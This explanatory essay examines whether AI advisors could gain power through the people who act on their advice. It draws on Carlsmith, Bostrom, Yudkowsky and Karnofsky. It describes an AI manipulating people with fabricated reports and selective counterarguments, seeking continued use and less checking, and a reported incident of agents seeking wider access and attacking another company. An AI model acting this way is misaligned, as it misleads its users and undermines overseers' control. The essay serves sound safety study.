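# Power-seeking by AI advisors through the people who act on their advice

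## What an AI advisor is and what it would mean for one to seek power

An AI advisor is an AI system whose only outputs are messages to people, who decide whether to act on them. Much of the literature calls such a system an oracle. Suppose a manufacturer asks one to design a battery factory. The advisor returns a long document with a floor plan, a list of machines and a choice of suppliers. Engineers read it, check the parts they know how to check, change a few and build the rest. Two years later, the factory is built, and the document has partly shaped its design. The advisor affected the factory only through the engineers' decisions, and they could have rejected its advice at any point before they spent the money.

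Suppose the advisor has its own goal for how the world turns out, and two designs would serve the manufacturer about equally well. One of them needs the advisor's help every week to keep the production line tuned. If the advisor recommends that design because the weekly contact will be useful to it later, it is seeking power through text alone. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a capable advisor would have reason to do this and whether its readers would let it succeed.

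### Advisors and agents with tools

A system is an advisor to the extent that its outputs can affect the world only through a person who reads them. The usual contrast is with an agent, a program that can run code, edit files, buy things or send requests over the internet, so that some of its outputs change the world before anyone reads them. In 2026 AI companies sell language models in both forms, and often it is the same model. A chat assistant writes text to a person, while a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands before anyone looks at the result. The difference is mostly in the software around the model, and a customer can turn a chat assistant into an agent by connecting an email account. Limiting a model to advice is therefore a design choice that can be reversed. Many chat assistants are mixed cases, because they search the web while composing a reply, and a search sends a request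 over the internet.

### Why different goals favour the same means

An *outcome-directed goal* is a goal about how the world turns out, such as a factory making as many batteries as possible over its lifetime. The goal of answering the present question well is different, because an advisor can fulfil it completely by writing a good answer. *Power* is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes it informally as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money and computing capacity fit that description, as does the trust of people who control either. *Power-seeking* means choosing an option because it increases one's power.

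*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means, such as resources, influence and continued operation, are useful for very different final goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to get money, because money buys chess books, tutoring and computing time. Despite the word "drive", the argument doesn't assume that the robot has an urge to get money, only that its chess will be worse if it ignores money. Omohundro also noted that a system might hire outside agents to do what it cannot do itself, and an advisor can act only through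 other people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its general form, arguing that some means make success more likely for many final goals in many situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. If both are right, a highly intelligent system could still have harmful goals, and one whose goals look harmless could still pursue them by harmful means.

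Carlsmith restricts the argument to systems that plan, meaning that they use a model of the world to choose outputs leading to outcomes they rate highly. The model must also be broad enough to represent what gaining power would do for them. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game board. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking deserves separate treatment from other failures because a system that seeks power has a reason to work against the people who want to correct it, whereas a nuclear plant that melts down does great damage but does not try to prevent the clean-up.

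In July 2026, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents with tools were working on security tasks that by mistake had no legitimate solution. They set up an unsanctioned message board, and hundreds of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, said the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Her interpretation draws on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. An advisor in the same position could only have asked someone for better access.

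### A small model of choice over time

Much of the technical work on this subject uses *Markov decision processes*, which model choice over time with four parts: states the world can be in, actions available in each state, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and rewards that score what happens. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each round counts relative to the one before it, so a reward three rounds away counts γ³ as much as the same reward now. A decision-maker with a γ close to 1 is patient and in effect looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

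The battery factory from the earlier example is now operating, and its advisor scores one point for every million batteries the plant makes in a year. The plant can be small or large, and it starts small. If the advisor sends the message "carry on", the plant stays small and the advisor scores 1 point that year. If it sends "expand", the plant closes for a year, during which the advisor scores nothing, then reopens as the large plant, which brings the advisor 3 points every year. We assume at first that the owner always follows the advice.

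- Carrying on forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ).
- Expanding once and then running the large plant is worth 3γ + 3γ² + …, which comes to 3γ/(1 − γ).

Expansion scores higher than the other policy whenever γ is above one third. At γ = 0.9 expansion is worth 27 points and the other policy 10, while at γ = 0.2 they are worth 0.75 and 1.25. The advisor's goal is the same in both cases, and only its patience differs. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, because an advisor that scored bicycles or vaccine doses instead of batteries at the same rates would recommend the same expansion.

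The transition probabilities represent the owner's freedom to refuse. Suppose the owner refuses half the time, and after each refusal the small plant runs as usual for that year and the advisor repeats its advice the next. At γ = 0.9, the policy of recommending expansion until the owner agrees is worth about 25.5 points, slightly less than the 27 it earns with an owner who always agrees. This assumes that a refusal only delays the advisor. The result would change considerably if the owner grew suspicious or replaced the advisor after the second attempt.

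Researchers have defined "power" precisely in several incompatible ways within such models. Alexander Turner and colleagues measure it by how well the best policy could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Their theorems about power-seeking use this measure, and critics object that the results depend heavily on which reward functions are included in the average. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from a comparison that needs no average. One state gives at least as much power as another if an agent in the first can bring about every future it could bring about from the second. This leaves many pairs of states unranked. For example, a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks.

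Oberman uses separate measures of power for the user and the advisor. The user's power is what they can still guarantee, for each thing they might want, no matter what messages they receive. The advisor's power is how far its messages could move events away from the course the user would have followed without it. This second measure counts the capacity to do harm as power, which is appropriate if the purpose is to judge a threat.

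### Letting AI only answer questions

The proposal to make AI safe by allowing it only to answer questions is older than the language models that now give advice. It is a form of boxing, which restricts a system's interface without changing its inner workings. The reasoning is that a system with bad goals can do little harm if it has no means of acting.

As early as 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that a mind could be contained if it could still give advice. He wrote that one locked in a house, thinking a million times faster than its keepers, could over the years come up with "'helpful advice' that would incidentally set you free". *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined Oracle AI, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, because controlling superintelligent systems in general had turned out harder than expected.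 It found that even this narrow version raised considerable challenges. Stuart Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), explains the idea's appeal. It describes two obviously dangerous kinds of superintelligence, a "genie" that tries to achieve its owner's wishes and a "sovereign" that acts on its own goals. A machine that answers questions looks benign by comparison, and the paper examines whether it is.

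Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to its widest audience. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the relevant chapter as saying that an oracle could be a tool with no agency or a rational agent that can act only by answering. The chapter adds that whoever can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI, so the system would be limited to answering questions only as long as its owners wanted it to be. Bostrom warned that an oracle might choose answers that "subtly manipulate us into promoting its own hidden agenda". As a partial remedy, he suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommended building an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers if superintelligence were known to be a decade away. He expected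 such a system to have an incentive to escape, to gain computing resources and to control which questions people ask it.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) modeled this worry as a Markov decision process. The oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked it a question, and it picks one output. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one eventually leads to the oracle's release. Release carries the highest reward, so any competent oracle picks that output. The model is deliberately pessimistic because they did not know how capable AI would become or how easily people could be manipulated, and they reasoned that a design that is safe in the worst case will also be safe in milder ones. As support, they mention informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, with surprising success. These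 experiments are weak evidence about machines, and the paper's argument does not depend on them.

Oberman describes a less dramatic way than escape for the reader of an AI's advice to matter. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. They were free to ignore the advice on every trip, but over many trips they lost the habit of using that freedom.

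### Three separate questions

In the driving example, the user really does lose control, but the assistant has no hidden aim. Cases like this are easy to confuse with that of the factory advisor that aims for weekly contact, because discussions of advisors tend to treat three questions as one.

Writers disagree about whether an AI advisor has goals about the world. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs at least a goal of answering questions, and that this goal must produce subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. A commenter in the reading-group thread *Superintelligence 16* took Bostrom to mean that a strong enough search process is already more or less a goal, but objected that one can run a general-purpose constraint solver and be fairly sure that no agent will emerge from the search. For Carlsmith, a system that can only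 answer questions may well count as an agent, but a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request has only generated a plan, unless it selected that plan to promote an objective of its own. The text could be identical in both cases, so it is hard to tell from an advisor's answers whether it is pursuing its own objective.

Even if an advisor has goals, they may not make influence useful. The factory advisor with γ = 0.2 has a goal about the world but still prefers the small plant, because the larger one's benefits come too late to affect its choice. Influence over later events is even less useful to an advisor whose goals end with the current answer.

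Whether messages can obtain that influence depends on people and institutions as much as on AI. The question can be answered even for systems with no long-range goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke, for example, describe news aggregators, which deliver stories that reinforce what their users already think, as very weak manipulative oracles. An experiment showing that a language model can change people's minds is evidence on this question but not on the other two. In their model, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the dangerous answer to all three questions, which suits a search for worst-case designs but doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

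People who answer these questions differently disagree about how dangerous an advisor is. Some think an advisor with goals about outcomes is no safer than an AI that acts directly, because it will choose its words to bring about those outcomes, just as it would choose its actions. Others think human choice makes an advisor much safer, since readers can refuse its advice, check its reasoning or ask someone else, and an advisor that needs their cooperation at every step can do far less than an agent that does not. A third group thinks an AI's training matters more than whether it advises or acts, and that an advisor is dangerous to the extent that its developers gave it goals that depend on what happens after someone reads its answer.

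## The case that an advisor with goals is no safer than an AI that acts

An agent with the goal of enlarging the battery factory can order the machines itself, whereas an advisor with the same goal has to get the owner to order them. People who consider the advisor no safer think this difference matters little, because a capable advisor would choose its words as carefully as the agent chooses its purchases. Their argument runs as follows:

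1. The advisor has an outcome-directed goal.
2. Its messages change what people do.
3. It can predict those changes well enough to compare possible messages by their results.
4. It will therefore choose messages by their effects on the world.
5. For most goals, some of the most useful effects are gains in the advisor's own influence, so it will choose some messages because they bring such gains.

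The argument so far is only that an advisor with goals would seek power. To conclude that the advisor is no safer than an agent, one must also show that relying on other people to act does not limit it much. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) include that step in an argument, which they neither endorse nor reject, about arbitrarily powerful AI. According to this argument, an AI can get around limits on its own actions because the world contains people it can direct in detail, as well as governments, companies and economic pressures.

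They add that a model can test this step only if it contains other agents who react flexibly to what the AI does. The characters in the video game *The Sims* are too inflexible. So is the factory owner in the model described earlier, who refuses with the same probability whatever the advisor writes. That model explains why an advisor might want the expansion, but it doesn't show whether an owner who wonders why the advisor keeps asking would agree to it.

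### What the premises require

In a later essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out the conditions that must hold before an AI seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. He groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions require that the AI can search over plans, that its behaviour on the occasion in question comes from such a search, and that it carries out the plan it picks. The search must also include plans for gaining power. Step 4 depends on all of these requirements, and premise 3 alone does not establish them. An advisor might know that a certain answer would bring the engineers back every week and still write that answer for other reasons. Carrying out a plan is also harder for some advisors than for others, since a chat assistant with no memory between conversations would have to rely on later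 copies of itself to continue what it started.

Under the motivation conditions, which spell out premise 1, the AI must care at least a little about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where extra computing power might help but there is no time to obtain it. An advisor generally has to care about a longer period than an agent does, because it must wait for people to act.

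Carlsmith spends most of the essay on incentives, which he thinks he treated too loosely in his earlier work. An AI with some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to, so he compares its best power-seeking option with its best alternative. Which one the AI prefers depends on the chance of success, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it must do to get that power, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with the alternative.

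Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how these fit together. Suppose the factory advisor expects 10 points if it recommends the design that runs without it. If it recommends the design that needs weekly tuning, it gets 14 points if the engineers accept its reasons, and 2 if they see through them and replace it. If the engineers accept with probability p, the second design's expected score is 14p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 10 only when p is above two thirds. If the advisor also dislikes misleading people, and loses 2 points whenever it tries, p must be above five sixths. Influence is useful to the advisor in every case, but whether it seeks influence depends on how likely the engineers are to catch it.

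Carlsmith expects ordinary AI development to produce systems that meet, or nearly meet, the agency and motivation conditions. He finds it much less clear that the incentive conditions will hold, even for superintelligent agents.

### What an advisor could want from its readers

Carlsmith's 2021 report includes in its examples of power-seeking causing humans to do things for an AI and increasing their reliance on it. An advisor could try both with messages alone. More specifically, it could want:

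- Continued use. Once people stop consulting an advisor, it can't affect anything further, so almost any long-range goal gives it a reason to stay in service.
- More computing power. A longer search finds better plans, whatever the plans are for.
- Wider access. A company's files and email would improve the advisor's predictions. Permission to act directly would end its dependence on readers.
- Easier questions. These mainly help an advisor whose goal is to answer as many questions correctly as possible. *Dreams of Friendliness* describes an extreme version in which the AI fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. An advisor with some other goal would gain less, mostly a better record and some spare computing time.
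- Less checking. Every check gives a reader the chance to reject a message that the advisor chose for its effects.
- Distrust of rival sources. A reader who asks someone else can compare the answers, so an advisor that discourages this protects its other gains.

An OpenAI experiment is a simple parallel to the last item. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them up so that the seekers couldn't use them to get past the hiders' defences. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of AIs discovering that resources are useful, including resources that only an opponent would use, but he notes that it is unclear how much planning these AIs did.

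People will also use an honest advisor more, give it more computing power and check it less if its advice is good, so these gains are poor evidence that an advisor has a hidden goal.

### From text to influence

The most obvious way for an advisor to influence a reader is to argue for what it wants, but the reader can at least examine an argument. Selective evidence is harder to resist, because every statement may be true and the reader would have to notice what is missing. Yudkowsky doubted that people could reliably resist either. He wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that human beings "are not secure systems", even against other humans.

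Both methods work better when the advisor has earned trust. Rushing's essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates this with a busy politician whose AI wants to turn them against a longtime aide. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the political damage. Now the AI says the aide is secretly working against the politician. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the aide has often been absent, a think tank report appears to show that the aide's foreign policy advice is poor, and constituents send angry emails. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available.

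Rushing argues that the politician has good reason to believe the AI because it has been right about surprising things before. This claim looks like all the AI's other advice, so it wouldn't put the politician on guard the way a sales pitch would. People who distrust such a capable system would also work more slowly, so they might lose out to people who trust it. Rushing claims only that an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, not that it could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

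The scenario assumes that the AI is already trying hard to persuade people of falsehoods, either because someone tampered with its training or because it seeks power, and that nobody has taken precautions. It therefore supports premise 2 but not premise 1. The AI in the scenario also does things a pure advisor cannot, such as sending fake emails and deciding which messages reach the politician's inbox. A pure advisor could still rely on its record of good advice and choose which counterarguments to present. If the chief of staff and the think tank consult the same system, it could also use their reports to persuade the politician, since they would look like independent confirmation. Rushing therefore recommends against large memory banks shared across a government, which would help copies of an AI coordinate.

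### Plans the reader cannot check

An advisor can sometimes get people to serve its goals without making them believe anything false. A commenter in the discussion *How might things change if we had an automatic, detailed rationale* imagines asking an oracle to design a microbe that makes healthy bacon. The oracle returns a genome and a document explaining how well the microbe makes bacon. The document may be accurate but omit the microbe's other effects. The oracle could also list every design it considered and why it rejected each one, but that would be more than people could review.

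In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the blogger Raemon reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every plan that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the effective plans involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and few plans happen to be compatible with them. On this view, the list is dangerous before any AI has chosen or done anything, and an oracle that only returned the highest-ranked plan could give its reader a catastrophic one. The reader could try to reject the bad plans, but might not recognise them and might have to go through a great many to find a good one.

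If Wentworth is right, an advisor can be dangerous even when premise 1 is false. But this danger differs from power-seeking by the advisor, because the plan may give power to whoever carries it out.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that the argument has the same form whatever the task. It clearly fails if the task is to win a chess game against a grandmaster instead of to cure cancer, since chess programs do this safely, though he was willing to concede it for taking over the galaxy. The argument doesn't establish where between these two tasks the danger begins, or why curing cancer is on the dangerous side. One reply was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the real world, so a system could probably solve a famous mathematical problem like the Riemann hypothesis safely. Ngo accepted this but asked why the danger should begin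 at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. I find no convincing answer in the exchange.

### Can an AI change history just by talking?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, heard a proposal from senior people in AI to have a powerful AI with great rhetorical skill persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would need only conversations, not a robot or a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if good arguments are enough to persuade the politicians, people can make those arguments now. But if the task takes far more persuasive power than people have, an AI with that much power is already dangerous.

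Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman persuasion is a dangerous skill if anything goes even slightly wrong with the AI's goals. They also argue that an AI with this skill would have others. To persuade people who are wary of it, an AI must predict how they might react to many possible messages and find a sequence of them that leads to an unlikely result. Yudkowsky and Soares think this requires general reasoning that would work equally well on other problems, including how to escape its operators' control. They say being surprised by this would be like training an AI to drive red cars and being surprised that it can also drive blue ones.

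The dilemma leaves out the possibility that an AI finds a good argument nobody has thought of yet, which people could then check for themselves. People could not have made that argument already, and it would not need superhuman persuasion to work.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of such an output. The AI proposes a proof of a statement that people have chosen, and a trusted program checks whether it is valid. Nobody has to trust the AI, and hardly anyone needs to read what it wrote, so premise 2 barely applies. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that this arrangement is dangerous, but they object that nobody has named a statement whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. "I am safe to use" doesn't qualify, because it isn't a mathematical statement. They accuse supporters of such proposals of a "shell game", in which supporters describe the AI as narrow when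 discussing safety and as almost unlimited when discussing benefits.

Checking the proof also doesn't control how the AI searches for it. In the discussion of *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, one participant points out that an AI may act in the world to get more computing power for particular computations. The hard part is to keep it optimising only within its narrow domain, as a chess program does. But an AI that can only send proofs to a checker has very few ways to ask anyone for more computing power.

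Their reply on proofs narrows the conclusion considerably. They ask what could save the world from superintelligence, and few people want an AI advisor for that. A system that checks contracts or finds errors in code can be valuable without changing history. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AIs that don't meet all of his conditions, for example because they care only about the near future.

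### Equally dangerous, or just not safe

Armstrong accepted that an advisor with goals still has a reason to seek power, but denied that it is as dangerous as an agent with the same goals. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he called oracles "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps or social engineering or become dependent on them. He also called them "still strictly safer than general AIs".

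One reason to agree with him is that an agent that can also talk has all of the advisor's options and more. The advisor's best plan can therefore never serve its goal better than the agent's best plan, and it does equally well only if no direct action would improve on talking. But the gap may be small. In the factory model, where refusals only delay the patient advisor, the advisor scores about 1.5 points less than the 27 an agent could score by expanding the plant itself. The comparison also assumes that people take the same precautions with both systems, but they might check an advisor less because they think it is harmless.

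Carlsmith's account of incentives helps explain why some people make the stronger claim. Much of the classic literature assumes an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and if it dislikes one way of gaining power, it can use another. Even a slight benefit from power may then be enough to make it seek power. An advisor would be in this position if it were so persuasive that its readers' freedom to refuse made almost no difference. If it is less persuasive than that, restricting it to messages lowers its chance of success. In the calculation above, a lower chance of success could also make the advisor prefer the honest design, so the restriction can affect what it tries to do as well as what it achieves.

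Yudkowsky argued early on, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a safe oracle would be hard to build, though he explicitly did not rule one out. Getting an AI to affect the world only by answering questions, in the way its programmers meant, is in his view a large alignment problem. A rule against all other effects is impossible to follow, since even a spinning hard drive slightly moves the things around it. In the comments he added that every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would add. A commenter on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* was more hopeful, estimating that an oracle, unlike an AI that carries out wishes, could be safe without sharing human values. The reply was that part of the difficulty might shift to phrasing the questions correctly.

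### Where would the goal come from?

Critics often ask why a system built to answer questions would care about anything else. Yudkowsky's answer, that answering well already requires goals, explains why an advisor might plan its own thinking. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI may predict events better if it plans what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, even if people decide whether to act on its output. But planning how to answer a question is very different from wanting a larger factory. Carlsmith himself warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task, because they tend to assume it must work as a human does.

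Customers may supply the missing goal. In his later essay, Carlsmith mentions requests such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing a retirement portfolio. To do these jobs well, an AI may have to care about results years away. But he sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited time horizons, and he expects many tasks to be too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful.

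A long-range goal could also arise by accident. Carlsmith suggests that developers might train an AI to be harmless and end up with one that tries to minimise harm into the distant future. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that accounts for how its predictions affect the world can have an incentive to make the world more predictable. It would then have a reason to influence people even though its developers asked only for accuracy. This depends on what the oracle learned to predict, since it could instead learn to forecast what would happen if it said nothing.

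## The case that human choice makes an advisor much safer

Suppose the factory advisor has a long-range goal and would like the engineers to come back every week for as long as the plant runs. It still can't install a machine itself. People who think human choice makes an advisor much safer can accept that it has goals and considerable skill. They argue that most of its plans would fail because it couldn't get people to act on them.

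### What an advisor has to get past

The owner can ignore the advice, wait a year before acting on it, show it to a consultant, or build one production line to the new design and see how it runs. The advisor's only way to prevent any of this is to write another message.

Large plans also need approval from more than one person. A factory design goes to engineers, a finance department, a bank and a planning authority, who have different reasons to reject it. In the earlier calculation, the advisor preferred the honest design whenever the misleading one had less than a two-thirds chance of being accepted. If a single reviewer would accept the misleading design 80% of the time, the advisor would try it. If a second reviewer is just as easy to fool but judges independently, the chance that both accept is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the advisor would prefer the honest design. With five such reviewers,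 the chance falls to about 33%. The reviewers don't have to be good at spotting deception, but their mistakes have to be independent, and they may not be if the reviewers ask the same AI for a summary.

An AI's attempts at influence also leave a record, because its advice is text that an employer can store, search and show to someone else. A human advisor can drop hints in a conversation that nobody records. An investigator can also ask the same model the same question a hundred times, with small changes, and check the answers for bias, whereas a human advisor would notice the repetition. This only helps if somebody keeps the records and looks at them.

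Employers have always taken advice from people with their own interests, and those people have seldom ended up in charge. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, Rushing's essay about a politician and an aide, compares AIs to technical advisors, who often exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. Politicians trust these advisors too much or too little. The commenter considers this a real problem, but not one that has been deadly to democracies. Rushing replied that human advisors could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians did nearly all the important thinking about whether an advisor was right and what the advisor stood to gain. An AI that summarises the documents and conversations reaching a politician would take over part of that thinking.

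The commenter had already made an exception for a world so confusing that leaders can't follow events even with help from opposing advisors, and agreed that very capable AIs would strongly tempt people to defer to them on every question. So the two disagree less than they first appear to. The comparison with human advisors works as long as readers can judge the advice, and neither of them claims it works after that.

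### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further and argued that a useful AI need not have goals at all. In his post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the institute, where Yudkowsky worked and which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

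His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't designed to raise a score through what the user does next, so it has no incentive to trick anyone into taking a particular route.

Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. If more data would help, the tool can explain what to collect and why. Karnofsky thought a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but saw no reason to expect it to manipulate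 the user deliberately. On this account, the user's freedom to refuse only has to protect against errors, which is much easier than protecting against deliberate manipulation.

Yudkowsky replied that year that showing someone a plan is simple to describe in English but harder to program, because programmers would have to specify how the program picks an explanation. One natural way is to have it predict what the user would believe after each explanation and choose the one that leads to the most accurate beliefs. But then the program is choosing words by their effects on a person. If the programmers instead score explanations by how well things turn out for the user, a false explanation may score best.

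He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die and nothing can prevent it. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the answers. He gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, where the only justification for a pawn move was a search tree of billions of move sequences. Karnofsky answered that software developers have repeatedly built understandable interfaces for programs that don't work the way people think. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won Netflix's competition to predict film ratings by blending 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to see why it made particular recommendations.

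Neither of them held that human approval makes no difference. A commenter under Karnofsky's post, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that he didn't mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents. In his longer reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Another commenter thought that an AI would need somewhat more intelligence to take over the world through plans that people follow without understanding them than by acting directly.

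Karnofsky limited his claim to programs in which developers can separate the scoring of actions from the display of results. This is a serious limitation today because a language model uses the same trained network to work out an answer and to word it.

### Keeping an advisor an advisor

Even a safe advisor helps little if its owners soon let it act. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he routinely writes a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Critics of oracles argue that companies and governments will do the same, since an AI that acts is faster and more useful.

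Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), argued that developers can coordinate more easily if they restrict AI to giving advice, as an “oracle”. Outside auditors might be able to verify a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen, whereas a rule about how much an agent may affect the world would be vague. He also expected a rogue employee to have more trouble turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent than removing the restraints from a well-behaved agent. If the oracle turned out too weak, people could ask it how to build a better one. He argued that society will have to agree at some point not to build more powerful but less safe systems, and suggested stopping at oracles.

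Byrnes assumed that the oracles give honest, non-manipulative answers, so his post defends advice as a policy and doesn't show that people could safely use an advisor with other goals. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking. One reply to the post objected that humans may technically remain in the loop without making much difference.

### How hard people are to persuade

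The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. He thinks this is why propaganda and election advertising mostly fail, or succeed mainly with people who already agreed. He adds that people often profess false beliefs without acting on them. For example, most people who said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring did nothing about it.

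Mercier's argument gives us good reason to expect people to resist an unfamiliar chatbot that makes strange requests. It is less reassuring about an advisor that has earned trust, as the politician's AI did, particularly if the advisor has no visible interest in the matter.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think human performance at this is already close to the limit. They also criticise tests in which subjects lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one set of tests, researchers asked some subjects only whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, while others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity voluntarily. Such results reveal little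 about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

The forum essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites a study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than humans in debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponents. It also cites reports that link chatbots to several suicides and to an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that chatbots can't contribute to terrible decisions. But it doesn't compare chatbots with trained human persuaders, and the debates didn't require anyone to act against their interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge because its comparison includes skilled and highly motivated people.

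Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a mix of controls that includes audits, monitoring, minimal access to systems, and reversible actions over relying on a person to approve every output. They expect such review to become a formality or to leave the firms that use it behind less careful competitors. In the factory case, an auditor might compare fifty plants that used the advisor's designs with fifty that didn't, and find that the first group needs far more AI support, a pattern no single engineer could see.

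### When a reader knows what the advisor wants

Economists have worked out how much messages can influence a reader who reasons well. Messages are *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending them and the reader can't verify them. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an advisor who knows something the reader doesn't, and whose interests differ from the reader's by an amount both know.

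Suppose the best number of new machines for the factory owner lies between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely, and only the advisor knows it. The advisor always wants the owner to buy 10 more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number bought and the number that side prefers, so if the owner learns only that the best number lies in a certain range, the owner does best to buy the midpoint of that range.

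If the owner believed exact figures, the advisor would add 10 to each. The owner would expect this and subtract 10, so the advisor would add 20, and so on. The owner therefore can't believe any exact figure, but can believe a rough statement. Suppose the advisor says either "fewer than 30" or "30 or more", and the owner buys 15 machines after the first statement and 65 after the second. When the best number is exactly 30, the advisor wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When the best number is lower, it prefers that the owner buy 15, and when it is higher, 65, so the advisor has no reason to lie.

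As the difference in interests grows, the owner learns less. If the advisor wants 20 extra machines, the dividing line falls from 30 to 10. If it wants 25 or more, no statement is credible, and the owner ignores the advice and buys 50.

On average, the advisor gains no extra machines by preferring them. With a difference of 10, the owner buys 15 machines 30% of the time and 65 machines 70% of the time, which averages 50, the same number the owner would buy without any advice. The advisor's preference only makes the advice less useful to both of them.

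### What selected evidence can achieve

An advisor may be able to offer evidence that a reader can't simply dismiss as talk. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their model, the persuader chooses which investigation to run, the reader knows how it works, and the persuader must report the result whatever it is.

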